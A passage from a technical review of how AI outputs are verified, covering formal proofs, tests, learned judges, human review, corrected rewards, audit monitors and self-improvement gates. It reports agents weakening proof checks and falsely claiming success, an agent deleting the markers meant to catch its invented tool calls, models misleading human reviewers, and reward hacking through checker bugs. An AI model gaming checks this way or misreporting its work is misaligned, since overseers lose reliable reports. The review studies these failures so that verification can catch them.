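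On a benchmark of harder programs, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way passed verification about 50% more often than one trained only on examples, and its specifications scored about 26% higher on rejecting wrong outputs (both relative gains). But the wrong outputs are a finite set of tests, which can miss cases like any test suite. They also measure how well a specification describes the existing program, so if the program has a bug, a specification must describe the bug to get the best possible score.

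When the goal is only to make a program faster, the existing program can serve as the specification. Ye and colleagues had agents rewrite functions in Lean and prove that the old and new versions gave the same output for every input. The agents produced faster versions, with proofs, for 156 of 189 functions. An agent can't gain speed by dropping a rare case, because the proof would fail. But the new version keeps any bugs in the old one, and the method doesn't cover code that reads files or calls programs outside Lean. Ye and colleagues also had agents translate software from other languages into Lean before optimizing it, but checked those translations only by testing.

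### Defects that survived nearly 50,000 proofs

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write security software in SPARK, a form of the Ada programming language designed for formal proof. The checker proved all 49,280 conditions it generated, yet the code contained serious defects.

In the code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, a function packed two bits into each number, which is right only for its smallest version. Test cases with known answers exposed the mistake in the larger versions. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, an agent swapped two fields when deriving the encryption keys. The initial exchange seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the program communicated with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

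For both modules, the agents had proved only that the code would run without errors such as overflow or reading outside an array. Nobody had proved that it computed the right values, so although these cases show how little some proofs establish, they aren't evidence that proofs of correct output fail. Even a proof of correct output wouldn't rule out the program leaking a secret through its running time. Philipp used separate tools to test for such leaks.

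The agents also interfered with the proof process. When one couldn't prove some conditions, it told the checker to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agents excluded sections of code from checking instead. Some exclusions were legitimate, so a person had to review them. Any gate that relies on a proof must also check that the system proposing the change hasn't altered the specification, added assumptions or reduced how much code is checked.

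### The case for rewarding proofs

Despite these problems, a sound proof checker never accepts a program that fails its specification, however many candidates it checks and however strongly they are optimised to pass. No learned judge or finite test suite can guarantee this. When a judge makes random mistakes, its chance of approving at least one wrong program grows with the number of candidates. Even with a proof checker, optimisation pressure can increase the share of accepted programs that meet the specification but not the intention, as happened with the trivial postconditions.

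This advantage matters most when training a model to prove theorems. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from a proof checker's verdicts on its own attempts, according to Tan. Even a mistranslated problem can provide a valid reward in such training. If a translator drops the condition that a number is positive, but the theorem is true without it, a proof of the altered theorem is still correct and rewarding it reinforces correct reasoning. If the altered theorem is false, a sound checker rejects every attempt and the problem only wastes computing time. Mistranslations that introduce contradictory assumptions are worse, because training on many of them would reward the model for finding contradictions instead of proving the intended results.

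A valid proof may be worthless as an answer to the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by proving a weaker version than he had intended. That proof is a valid success for a model learning to prove theorems, but a mathematician who wanted the original result still doesn't have it. Programs are like the mathematician's case, since people want a sorting function to sort and gain nothing from a proof that an empty list is in order.

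The guarantee also depends on the software around the kernel. A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof-search command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter evaluator that limits which assumptions and commands a proof may use. A developer who rewards a model for proofs needs such safeguards, because training can reinforce outputs that exploit flaws in the checking software, just as it can with flaws in a test suite.

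Proofs can catch faults that tests miss when a good specification exists. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds specifications to the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and to the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks' hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught. Agents solved many more tasks when given a correct specification, but gained nothing from writing their own because they left out part of the required behaviour. Proof isn't yet an option for some software. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which describes a system that improves programs for graphics processors, rules out proof because the best tool it found covered only about 16% of the system's problems.

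### From a correct program to a better model

A proof that a sorting function is correct justifies using that function, provided that the specification is right. It is much weaker evidence for updating the model that wrote the function. If developers reward the model for writing it, the update also affects how the model writes other programs and answers unrelated questions, which the proof does not cover.

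To prove that an update improves a model's general behaviour, someone would need a formal definition of better behaviour across all the tasks the model might face and a way to derive that behaviour from billions of changed weights. No current proof does this for a language model. Developers who train only on checked proofs still have to test the resulting model on new tasks, and those tests, like any tests, have sampling error and gaps in coverage.

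## Can the sources of evidence be ranked on one scale?

One possible way to decide what a verdict can justify is to rank the sources of evidence, with proofs at the top, because only a proof covers every input, and a system's own claims at the bottom. Three works from the summer of 2026 contain such rankings. Two of them broadly agree about the top and the bottom, but all three put human judgement in different places.

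### Three published rankings

Chen and colleagues' survey of recursive self-improvement has four levels. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, has eight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives engineers a list of ways to check an agent's work.

| Ranking | Order, strongest first | Ordered by | Place of human judgement | Evidence offered |
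|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Formal verifiers; execution, such as tests and benchmarks; learned judges; a model's own confidence or consistency | Reliability | Not one of the four levels | A pattern across 1,250 papers |
| Ding and colleagues | Formal verifiers; executable tests; physical experiments and simulators; cited sources; learned rewards; human experts; agreement among agents; a model's own judgement | Soundness and resistance to gaming | Sixth of eight | Argument, with examples from many fields |
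| Roitman | Human review, labelled the gold standard | Reliability | First | Engineering advice |

Chen and colleagues observe that systems have improved themselves most where the signal ranks highest, but they call this "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law". The caution is justified because the papers differ in their tasks as well as their verifiers. Systems that learn from proofs work on mathematics, while systems that learn from a judge's opinion often work on tasks such as research papers, so some of the difference in progress may come from the tasks.

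*OpenComputer* (2026) compares how human annotators, a hard-coded program and a language-model judge assessed the same 120 attempts at computer tasks. The program agreed with the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the judge agreed with it on 95, which supports ranking execution-based checks above language-model judges. But the program could read the application's final state, while the judge worked from screenshots and the agent's record, so some of the program's advantage may come from seeing better evidence.

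Judges also differ greatly from one another. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a false-positive rate near zero for its model-based verifier, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier ones. Giving the earlier verifiers the same underlying model improved them only modestly. A judge's design can therefore matter as much as its rank in a hierarchy of evidence sources.

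For the bottom level, Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside information, the amount of new information in the revisions fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round made it rise again. This measure does not show whether the revisions improved the work.

Ding and colleagues say that soundness and resistance to gaming rise together along their eight-tier scale, but their placement of human experts below learned rewards is a problem. They note that an agent can mislead an expert, but they also say that a learned verifier "is itself a model and can therefore be gamed". Since many reward models learn from human comparisons, this order ranks an imitation of human judgment above the judgment itself. The scale makes more sense as a ranking of how automatic each check is, which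 Ding and colleagues also mention.

Roitman's guide uses the label "gold standard" for both deterministic verifiers and human review. It also describes the test-based reward in a sample program as "tamper-proof and perfectly aligned". The sample's only test checks that a function adding 2 and 3 returns 5, so a function that always returns 5 would earn full reward.

### Where a single order breaks down

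Whether a proof or a good hidden test suite is stronger evidence depends on the specification. A sorting function that always returns an empty list can be proved correct under a weak specification, but almost any hidden test would expose it. If the specification is complete and a different function fails on one input in 10,000, a hidden suite of 100 random inputs would miss the fault 99% of the time, but a sound proof checker would never accept a proof that the function is correct.

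The ranking of tests and judges can reverse during training, even if neither is changed. Suppose a test suite accepts 15% of wrong programs, each for a different reason, while a judge accepts only the 1% that contain a certain phrase. If both accept every correct program, the tests have a J of 0.85 and the judge has a J of 0.99. The judge is better for selecting among programs from a model that has never trained against it. But if the judge supplies the training reward and the model learns to put the phrase in 60% of its wrong programs, the judge's J falls to 0.4. Training on the tests would leave their J near 0.85 as long as the faults they miss don't carry over from one problem to the next. In real training runs, Zhang's leaky tests caused no detectable loss, while an arithmetic verifier with an initial J of at least 0.85 led to near-total failure.

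The strength of a check also depends on which system it is checking. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports how often models reached an answer without doing the work, usually by making up a value that happened to match the expected one. On the same 97 tasks, Opus and Sonnet did this in about one run in eight, and GPT-Sol did it in half. Among runs recorded as passes, Opus did it in 1 of 22 and GPT-Sol in 10 of 21. The samples are small, but a pass from Opus was clearly better evidence than a pass from GPT-Sol.

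A check can even lose its value partway through a single run. Chen and colleagues describe an automated system that managed the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks. Its candidates began setting records on an internal development metric without improving on the external target, so the system began counting a high internal score against a candidate. The metric was still an executable benchmark, the second-highest level in the hierarchy, but its scores had become misleading.

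Some verifiers don't fit on one level. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which language models extract claims from an agent's work, run checks on them and review the results. In one case, the system produced an executable counterexample to a solution that the benchmark had rewarded. Language models decided what to check, but anyone can rerun the counterexample without trusting the models.

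One output can also contain several claims supported by different sources of evidence. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that chooses what a telescope should observe and then interprets the result. Follow-up observations test the choice of target, but nothing in the loop tests the interpretation. They conclude that a system's trustworthiness has to be described claim by claim, and warn that people tend to trust the other claims more because of the best-supported one. They acknowledge that this weakens the case for using their own ladder to grade whole systems.

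### Comparing sources on several dimensions

The Qwen Team propose three dimensions in *The Verification Horizon*. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent it reflects. Robustness is whether its judgements hold up on varied and adversarial outputs, including those of a model that is optimising against it. In their view, most existing approaches achieve only two of the three:

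- Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust, but cover only a thin layer of the intent.
- Language-model judges are scalable and faithful, but a model that keeps improving can exploit them.
- Human experts are faithful and robust, but can't review enough outputs.

Ranking sources of evidence by reliability leaves out the trade-off between how reliable a signal is and how many tasks it applies to. A checker can determine exactly whether a list is in order, but checking whether a web page is pleasant to use takes open-ended judgement, which is easier to fool. Chen and colleagues similarly note that the more reliable signals apply to fewer tasks.

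Three dimensions still leave out some differences that affect what a verdict can justify, such as the direction of the errors. A mathematics checker that often rejects right answers but almost never accepts wrong ones is a good basis for adopting an answer but a poor basis for vetoing one. A judge with the opposite errors is more useful as a veto.

Sources of evidence also differ in how independent they are of the system. Two models can share a blind spot even if neither has learned to exploit the other. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests one design in which a separate model reviews the finished work without seeing the earlier conversation. This keeps the first model's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, but doesn't remove errors that both models learned in training. A judge also loses independence if it relies on the agent's own account. The verifier in *Evidence-First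 Agentic Verification* (2026) therefore checks an agent's claims against the state of the environment and the record of the agent's actions. On 100 personal-assistant tasks, it matched human labels better than four other verifiers did, whichever of eight models it ran on.

The table compares human review and the five sources of evidence as developers typically use them. Good or bad design can change almost any entry.

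| Source | Usual errors | Can the system exploit them? | Coverage of the intent | Independence from the system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own claims | Accepts its own mistakes | Very easily | Broad in principle | None | Almost none |
| Learned judge | Often accepts wrong outputs that look right | Easily, if it can produce the trigger | Broad, but limited by the instructions or rubric | Partial, since models share errors | Low |
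| Visible tests | Accept faults they don't cover; sometimes reject valid solutions | Yes, by storing answers or reaching the grader | Only the behaviour tested | Low if the system can edit them | Low to run |
| Hidden tests | The same | Less easily, until reuse reveals too much | Only the behaviour tested | High while they stay unused | Low to run, high to replace |
| Formal proof | Accepts anything the specification allows; may reject correct programs | Only through the specification or flaws in the checking software | Whatever the specification states | High if someone else wrote the specification | Low to check, high to specify and prove |
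| Human review | Both kinds, depending on time and access | Yes, by persuasion | Broadest | High, unless reviewers rely on the system's account | High |

No source of evidence in the table is best on every criterion. Formal proof is the hardest to exploit, but someone must first state the intent exactly, which nobody can do for many tasks.

### How good is human judgement?

The person who asked for the work is the most direct source available on what was intended, and can recognise a mistake that nobody thought to rule out in advance, such as the wrong median that met its specification. A hired expert is a less direct source, because the expert must also infer what the person wanted.

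Researchers usually measure other verifiers against human verdicts, as *OpenComputer* did, which makes human errors easy to overlook. The verifier with the near-zero false-positive rate agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, so a disagreement between it and one reviewer doesn't show which of them is wrong. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that human judgement is slow and expensive, and that disagreement between annotators limits its reliability. Developers often don't know how large this problem is. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), most major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences, don't report how often their annotators agreed.

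Reviewers also need to see the parts of the work that could contain faults, and to check them carefully. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which people guided a coding agent but saw only what its programs displayed. The agent never fully completed a task, because the faults lay in code the reviewers couldn't see. Letting them see the code solved the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people checked AI outputs more carefully when checking took less work or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. A person who skims a long code change and approves it adds very little evidence.

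*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that optimisation can mislead human reviewers. Reviewers had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories, or solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but reviewers accepted more of their wrong outputs. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

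The training behind those outputs had serious flaws, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) show in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The missing text doesn't fully explain the hacking, because when they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the hacking did not return.

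This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it has less bearing on whether people can be misled. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. In the original study, reviewers with a few minutes each accepted more of the wrong answers, whatever made those answers more convincing. The original study is therefore reasonable evidence that optimisation can raise a human reviewer's false-positive rate, but poor evidence of how much it does so in practice.

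The Qwen Team may describe human experts as robust partly because developers rarely optimise against them directly. People are too slow to judge every output in a large training run, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate their judgements and optimise against that. Users are the exception, because a popular product can collect their reactions on a huge scale. The Qwen Team consider this feedback fairly robust, since users judge whether the work was useful to them. Chandna and colleagues, however, say that production systems optimised for user feedback have already learned to mislead people. Both could be right, because users will often find out whether a program works by running it, but may never learn that a persuasive medical answer they rated was wrong.

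### What remains of the usual order

Some sources of evidence rank the same way on any task. A proof that a program meets a specification is at least as strong as all the correctly run tests whose expected results follow from that specification, because the program will pass every one of them. A test is stronger evidence about anything the specification leaves out. Hidden tests are better evidence than the same tests made visible, because the system has fewer ways to pass them without solving the problem. Adding outside information to a self-assessment can't lower the best accuracy a developer could get from it, because the developer could ignore the addition. A badly chosen rule for using that information can still do harm. For example, discarding every answer that a tool rejected made majority voting worse.

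These comparisons produce only a partial order, in which some pairs of sources have a fixed ranking and others don't. Tests usually provide better evidence than judges when a program can inspect the result directly, such as a file that an agent was supposed to create. Tests are little help in deciding whether an explanation is clear, so a judge or a person provides better evidence for that, despite being easier to fool. Human review can rank near the top when the reviewer wanted the result, can try it out and has enough time. It can rank near the bottom when a tired reviewer sees only the agent's summary.

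Self-assessment usually deserves its low rank, but not on every task. Models' judgments of their own Countdown expressions worked as a reward. A separate judge that accepted any answer containing a stock phrase would have been a worse reward, yet every published hierarchy that ranks both would place the judge at least as high as self-assessment.

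## How can a weak check be used without trusting it fully?

Some checks are reliable only when they reject an answer. Suppose a check tests for a condition that every right answer must meet, but that 60% of wrong answers also meet. If 10 of 100 answers are right, the check accepts those 10 along with 54 wrong ones, and rejects the other 36. An accepted answer has about a 16% chance of being right, up from 10% before the check, while a rejected answer is certainly wrong.

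Acceptance and rejection therefore need separate weights. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong ones accepted, and rejection multiplies them by the corresponding ratio of rejection rates. The table compares this check with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that errs in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi report that, in tests with synthetic wrong answers, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

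| Check | Acceptance multiplies the odds by | Rejection multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | 1.7 | 0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 30 | 0.40 |

Several weak checks can together give strong evidence that an answer is right. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) simulated a system that returns an answer only if every check accepts it, and two checks raised the share of right answers from 55% to 98%. Each check multiplied the odds by about six. It would take nine checks as weak as the necessary-condition check to get from 10% to 90%, and their errors would have to be independent, which is rare in practice.

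### Learning only from rejections

If GRPO used the necessary-condition check as its reward, each accepted answer would have an advantage of +0.75 and each rejected one −1.33. A kind of wrong answer that always passes the check would therefore get the same advantage as a right one.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose an algorithm, NOPO, that never reinforces accepted answers directly:

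1. The model samples 16 answers to a problem, and the check accepts or rejects each one.
2. The algorithm makes each rejected answer less probable.
3. It scales that change by the share of the group that the check accepted. If the check accepts 4 of the 16, the change has a quarter of its full strength. If it accepts none, the group has no effect.

For each rejected answer, the algorithm minimises

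loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β)

Here π is the current model's probability for the answer, π_ref is the starting model's, and β is 0.1. The pressure on an answer weakens as the answer becomes less likely, and halves once π has fallen to about 1/59,000 of π_ref. An answer of 1,000 tokens reaches that point when the probability of each token has fallen by only about 1%.

The third step addresses a weakness of learning from failures, which is that the model learns what to avoid but not what to do instead. If all 16 answers fail, suppressing them may just produce new failures. Without this step, the larger of the two models tested did worse on all five benchmarks, by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

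Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with three kinds of check. The table gives the error rates for the smaller model before training.

| Task | Check used in training | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (three benchmarks) | The problem's public tests | 88–91% | 21–65% |
| Logic puzzles | Format and permitted values, ignoring the clues | 35% | 73% |
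| Olympiad mathematics | The same model, looking for a specific error | 12.5% | 46% |

In the first two rows, every rejected answer was wrong by definition, because passing the check is part of the full standard of correctness. A faulty public test would therefore go unnoticed. The mathematics check could reject correct answers, but the model was prompted to accept an answer when in doubt, and 96% of its rejections were right.

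Averaged over the five benchmarks, the smaller model solved 46.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after training with this method. The larger model's scores were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. These runs used the same problems for training and testing, but the gains weren't just memorisation. When the smaller model was trained on one programming benchmark, CodeContests, its average on three others rose from 23.7% to 29.5%, compared with 23.3% after GRPO.

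The advantage over GRPO depends on how many attempts the model gets, as the smaller model's results on CodeContests show:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is much better for a user who wants one answer. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO lowered first-attempt accuracy from 26.0% to 25.3%. NOPO helps when someone can pick out a right answer from many, which a developer with only a weak check may not be able to do. The public tests on CodeContests would select right answers fairly well, since only 16.6% of the programs they accepted from the trained model were wrong. Selection would be much harder on the logic puzzles, where most accepted answers were wrong before training.

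Rejections alone also can't separate right answers from wrong ones that pass. In the opening example, removing every rejected answer would raise the share of right answers only to 16%, unless the model learned something more general from its failures. A shortcut that always passes would also remain, though the training wouldn't directly reinforce it.

NOPO needs a check that catches a reasonable share of failures. On olympiad mathematics, where the check caught about a tenth of them, NOPO finished 0.9 points above GRPO with one model and 0.5 below with the other. Long training on rejections can also make a model's outputs increasingly random. Xu and colleagues stopped training at 150 steps and, when outputs became increasingly random, kept the last checkpoint saved before that happened.

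A rejection used in training must also reflect a fault in the answer. Aksu recommends treating a timeout or a crashed check as a rejection. This is sensible for a gate because it lets nothing unchecked through. In NOPO, the same rule would suppress correct answers whenever the testing system failed, so a training system needs a separate verdict for "no result".

### Correcting for known error rates

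When a verifier makes both kinds of error at roughly known rates, developers can adjust the update instead of ignoring one verdict. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the reward and divides the result by J, while the forward correction subtracts the true-positive rate from the reward. The table applies both corrections to a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones.

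| | Value if accepted | Value if rejected | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction recovers the oracle reward on average, but dividing by J magnifies chance variation when J is small. In tests with deliberately wrong error-rate estimates, its results got worse when the estimates were too high. The forward correction was less sensitive to wrong estimates, and it needs only the false-negative rate. Like NOPO, it learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely.

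GRPO's usual formula would cancel both corrections. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and so do the corrected values 1.29, 1.29, −0.14 and −0.14, because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass this normalisation, so some of the benefit in their comparisons may come from that change rather than from the corrections. If error rates are constant and J is positive, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average.

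### Estimating the error rate by appeal

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random tenth of a rule-based checker's rejections to TinyV, a small language model that judges answers. Suppose the rule checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600. If TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it sees, about 100 of the 600 rejections are probably wrong, so the estimated false-negative rate is 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. They average this estimate over successive steps. The method assumes that the rule checker's acceptances are right and that TinyV overturns only wrong rejections.

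The table shows average first-attempt scores on six mathematics benchmarks after training with real verifiers.

| Model | Rule checker alone | With appeals | With appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone lowered the score for three of the four models. Adding the forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule checker. A language-model judge used as the only reward did worse than the rule checker in every case. With eight attempts per problem, the corrected method scored slightly below the rule checker for two models, so the improvement is modest and not uniform.

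The corrections made a much larger difference when Cai and colleagues deliberately made the verifier's errors depend on an answer's format. The verifier wrongly rejected 45% of right answers in formats such as decimals, but only 5% in standard formats, and it accepted 20% of all wrong answers. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2 and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9.

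In a separate experiment, training with planted noise also damaged unrelated abilities. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 without correction, but was 74.2 with the forward correction.

The format experiment is a weaker test of systematic errors than it seems, because a model could avoid the format-dependent false negatives by writing standard answers, and no format made a wrong answer more likely to pass. J was also at least 0.35 in every format, so the error rates alone don't easily explain the large loss without correction.

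### Errors that no rescaling can fix

Both corrections depend only on the verdict, so they treat every accepted answer to a question alike. Suppose the right answer is 113, but the answer key lists 116, which is also the model's most common mistake. The backward correction in the table would give every 116 a reward of 1.29 and every 113 a reward of −0.14. The model would still learn the mistake, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change which answer is rewarded more.

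The corrections assume that, given whether an answer is right, the verifier's verdict is unrelated to how an update would change the model. If the two are related, a covariance term remains after the correction, and Cai and colleagues recommend also improving the verifier. Wrong labels drawn from a model's own errors violate this assumption. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of these supposedly wrong labels were actually right, so labels that were all wrong might reduce accuracy by more than the loss described earlier.

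### Weighting votes instead of discarding answers

An outside check can sometimes keep a model's most common mistake from becoming the label. In the majority-vote experiments described earlier, most of a tool's approvals were wrong. They still helped when used to give votes extra weight, but did harm when used as a filter.

In a made-up example, each answer the tool approves counts as five votes and every other answer as one. On one question, 4 answers are 113, which is right, and 10 are 116. If the tool approves three of the 113s and one of the 116s, the right answer wins by 16 votes to 14. On another question, 20 answers are right and 3 share the same mistake, but the tool approves two of the mistaken ones and none of the right ones. The right answer still wins, by 20 votes to 11. A filter that kept only approved answers would get the first question right but choose the mistake on the second.

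A tool's approval can justify giving an answer extra weight in a vote even when most approved answers are wrong. Filtering out the answers it rejects also relies on its rejections, which may be much less reliable. The right weight depends on how often the tool approves wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. If the weight is too large, rejected answers will hardly count, and the vote will act like a filter.

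### A minimum standard for learned checks

Developers can also refuse to use a check until it meets a minimum standard. *SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves planning agents by writing a small verifier for each requirement, such as staying within a travel budget. The system accepts a verifier only if at least 80% of the violations it flags are real (precision) and it flags at least 55% of real violations (recall). Both are measured against the benchmark's grading of earlier plans.

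Budget and hotel-rating checks made no errors on the measured examples. A check for whether a restaurant was the closest to an attraction caught no real violations, because the available data didn't include distances.

Kulkarni and colleagues chose the two floors without deriving them. It makes sense to demand more precision than recall, since a missed violation leaves the plan as it was, whereas a false alarm may lead the agent to damage a good plan. But the precision needed depends on the repairs. If an attempted repair fixes a real violation with probability a and spoils a sound plan with probability b, and the two outcomes matter equally, acting on an alarm helps on average when

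precision > b / (a + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, precision above 29% is enough. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, precision must exceed 83%, so a verifier that just met the 80% floor would do harm.

For travel plans, the system's own search produced a program with a much stricter rule. The program acted only on verifiers with a measured precision of at least 0.98, or 0.999 for common-sense requirements such as having valid meals. It kept a repair only if the repair reduced the number of failures these verifiers found and caused no new ones.

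Confirming such high precision takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that precision exceeds 0.98, a developer would need about 150 alarms with no false ones, and for 0.999 about 3,000. The system generated only 733 travel plans during its whole search, so a measured precision of 0.999 can mean little more than that nobody had seen a false alarm.

The average score rose from 76 to 84 on travel and from 83 to 94 on shopping. But the shopping score didn't penalise unwanted items, and the system learned to add products to the cart without removing any. A floor on each small verifier doesn't prevent the system from exploiting a flaw in the overall score.

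### Keeping a check out of the reward

Developers can keep some checks solely for auditing. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid detection rather than stop the behaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its answers and a monitor flags 80% of those, with no false alarms. If the flags don't affect the reward, the monitor flags 8% of all answers, and a developer who knows its detection rate can estimate how often the model cheats. If training penalises flagged answers, the kinds of cheating the monitor catches become rarer, but the 2% of answers with undetected cheating still earn full reward, and that kind of cheating may spread. When the flags disappear, the developer can't tell whether the model has stopped cheating or now cheats only in ways the monitor misses.

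Xu and colleagues trained on the public tests and used the full test suites only to measure the results. This separate check let them detect two changes after GRPO training on CodeContests that the training reward could not have shown: a larger share of the accepted programs was wrong, and the public tests caught a smaller share of the wrong programs.

Keeping a good check out of the reward means giving up verdicts that could improve training. Occasional oracle steps rescued some of the arithmetic runs, and refitting a judge on executed results recovered much of the true reward lost with a frozen judge. A developer with a limited number of reliable labels can use some for these purposes and reserve a random sample for auditing.

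Even a small reserve of accurate checks can be useful. If an accurate audit of 300 randomly chosen accepted answers finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's accepted answers are wrong. This figure applies only to the model that produced those answers, so the developer has to audit new ones each time the model changes.

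## When may a change be adopted without human approval?

Without human approval, an automated gate must test whether a proposed version of a system is better than the current one. The strictest gate would accept only changes proven to help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system with such a gate. Later systems use weaker evidence instead of proof.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

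A Gödel machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. The proofs use axioms describing the machine's hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as its expected total future reward. When the search finds a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worthwhile.

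A Gödel machine, which nobody has built in full, has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some improvements are unprovable in principle, because every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and others would take too long to prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either, but engineers routinely adopt changes because they worked in tests. A proof would also be only as reliable as its axioms about the environment and the reward.

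*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with benchmark scores. The system starts with one coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never change. At each step, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studies its benchmark logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on ten coding tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well.

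After 80 steps, the success rate on tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the best of many agents had probably inflated the score on those 50 tasks. Still, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it, so much of the improvement was real.

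A new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it didn't beat its parent. The best SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two drops in score, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have ended that lineage before it produced this agent. The lenient rule was reasonable because the agents ran in isolated environments and the researchers didn't put any of them to real use. Keeping a version for further experiments requires much less evidence than deploying it.

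In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from making up tool calls. In very long conversations, the underlying model sometimes claimed to have run tests and invented the results. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to its record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call and the agent lost points. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

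The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report more frequent hacking when it was visible. But the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence. The researchers caught the hack, whereas an automatic gate that relied on the score would have selected the agent that cheated.

Even honest systems can adopt bad changes if they only read about past failures and never test the repair. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies an optimiser that rewrites another agent's prompts, tools and workflow, and may also rewrite its own. The original agent solved 34.0% of 108 test tasks. When the optimiser could rewrite itself but couldn't run its drafts, six rounds produced no version that beat the original on a separate validation set. When it could first try each draft on a training task, the final agent solved 41.1% of the test tasks.

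An optimiser that could run drafts but not rewrite itself reached 39.8%, and one that could do neither reached 39.2%. There was only one run per setting, so the small differences among the three successful runs mean little. In the failed run, the validation set let the developers reject the change and keep the original agent.

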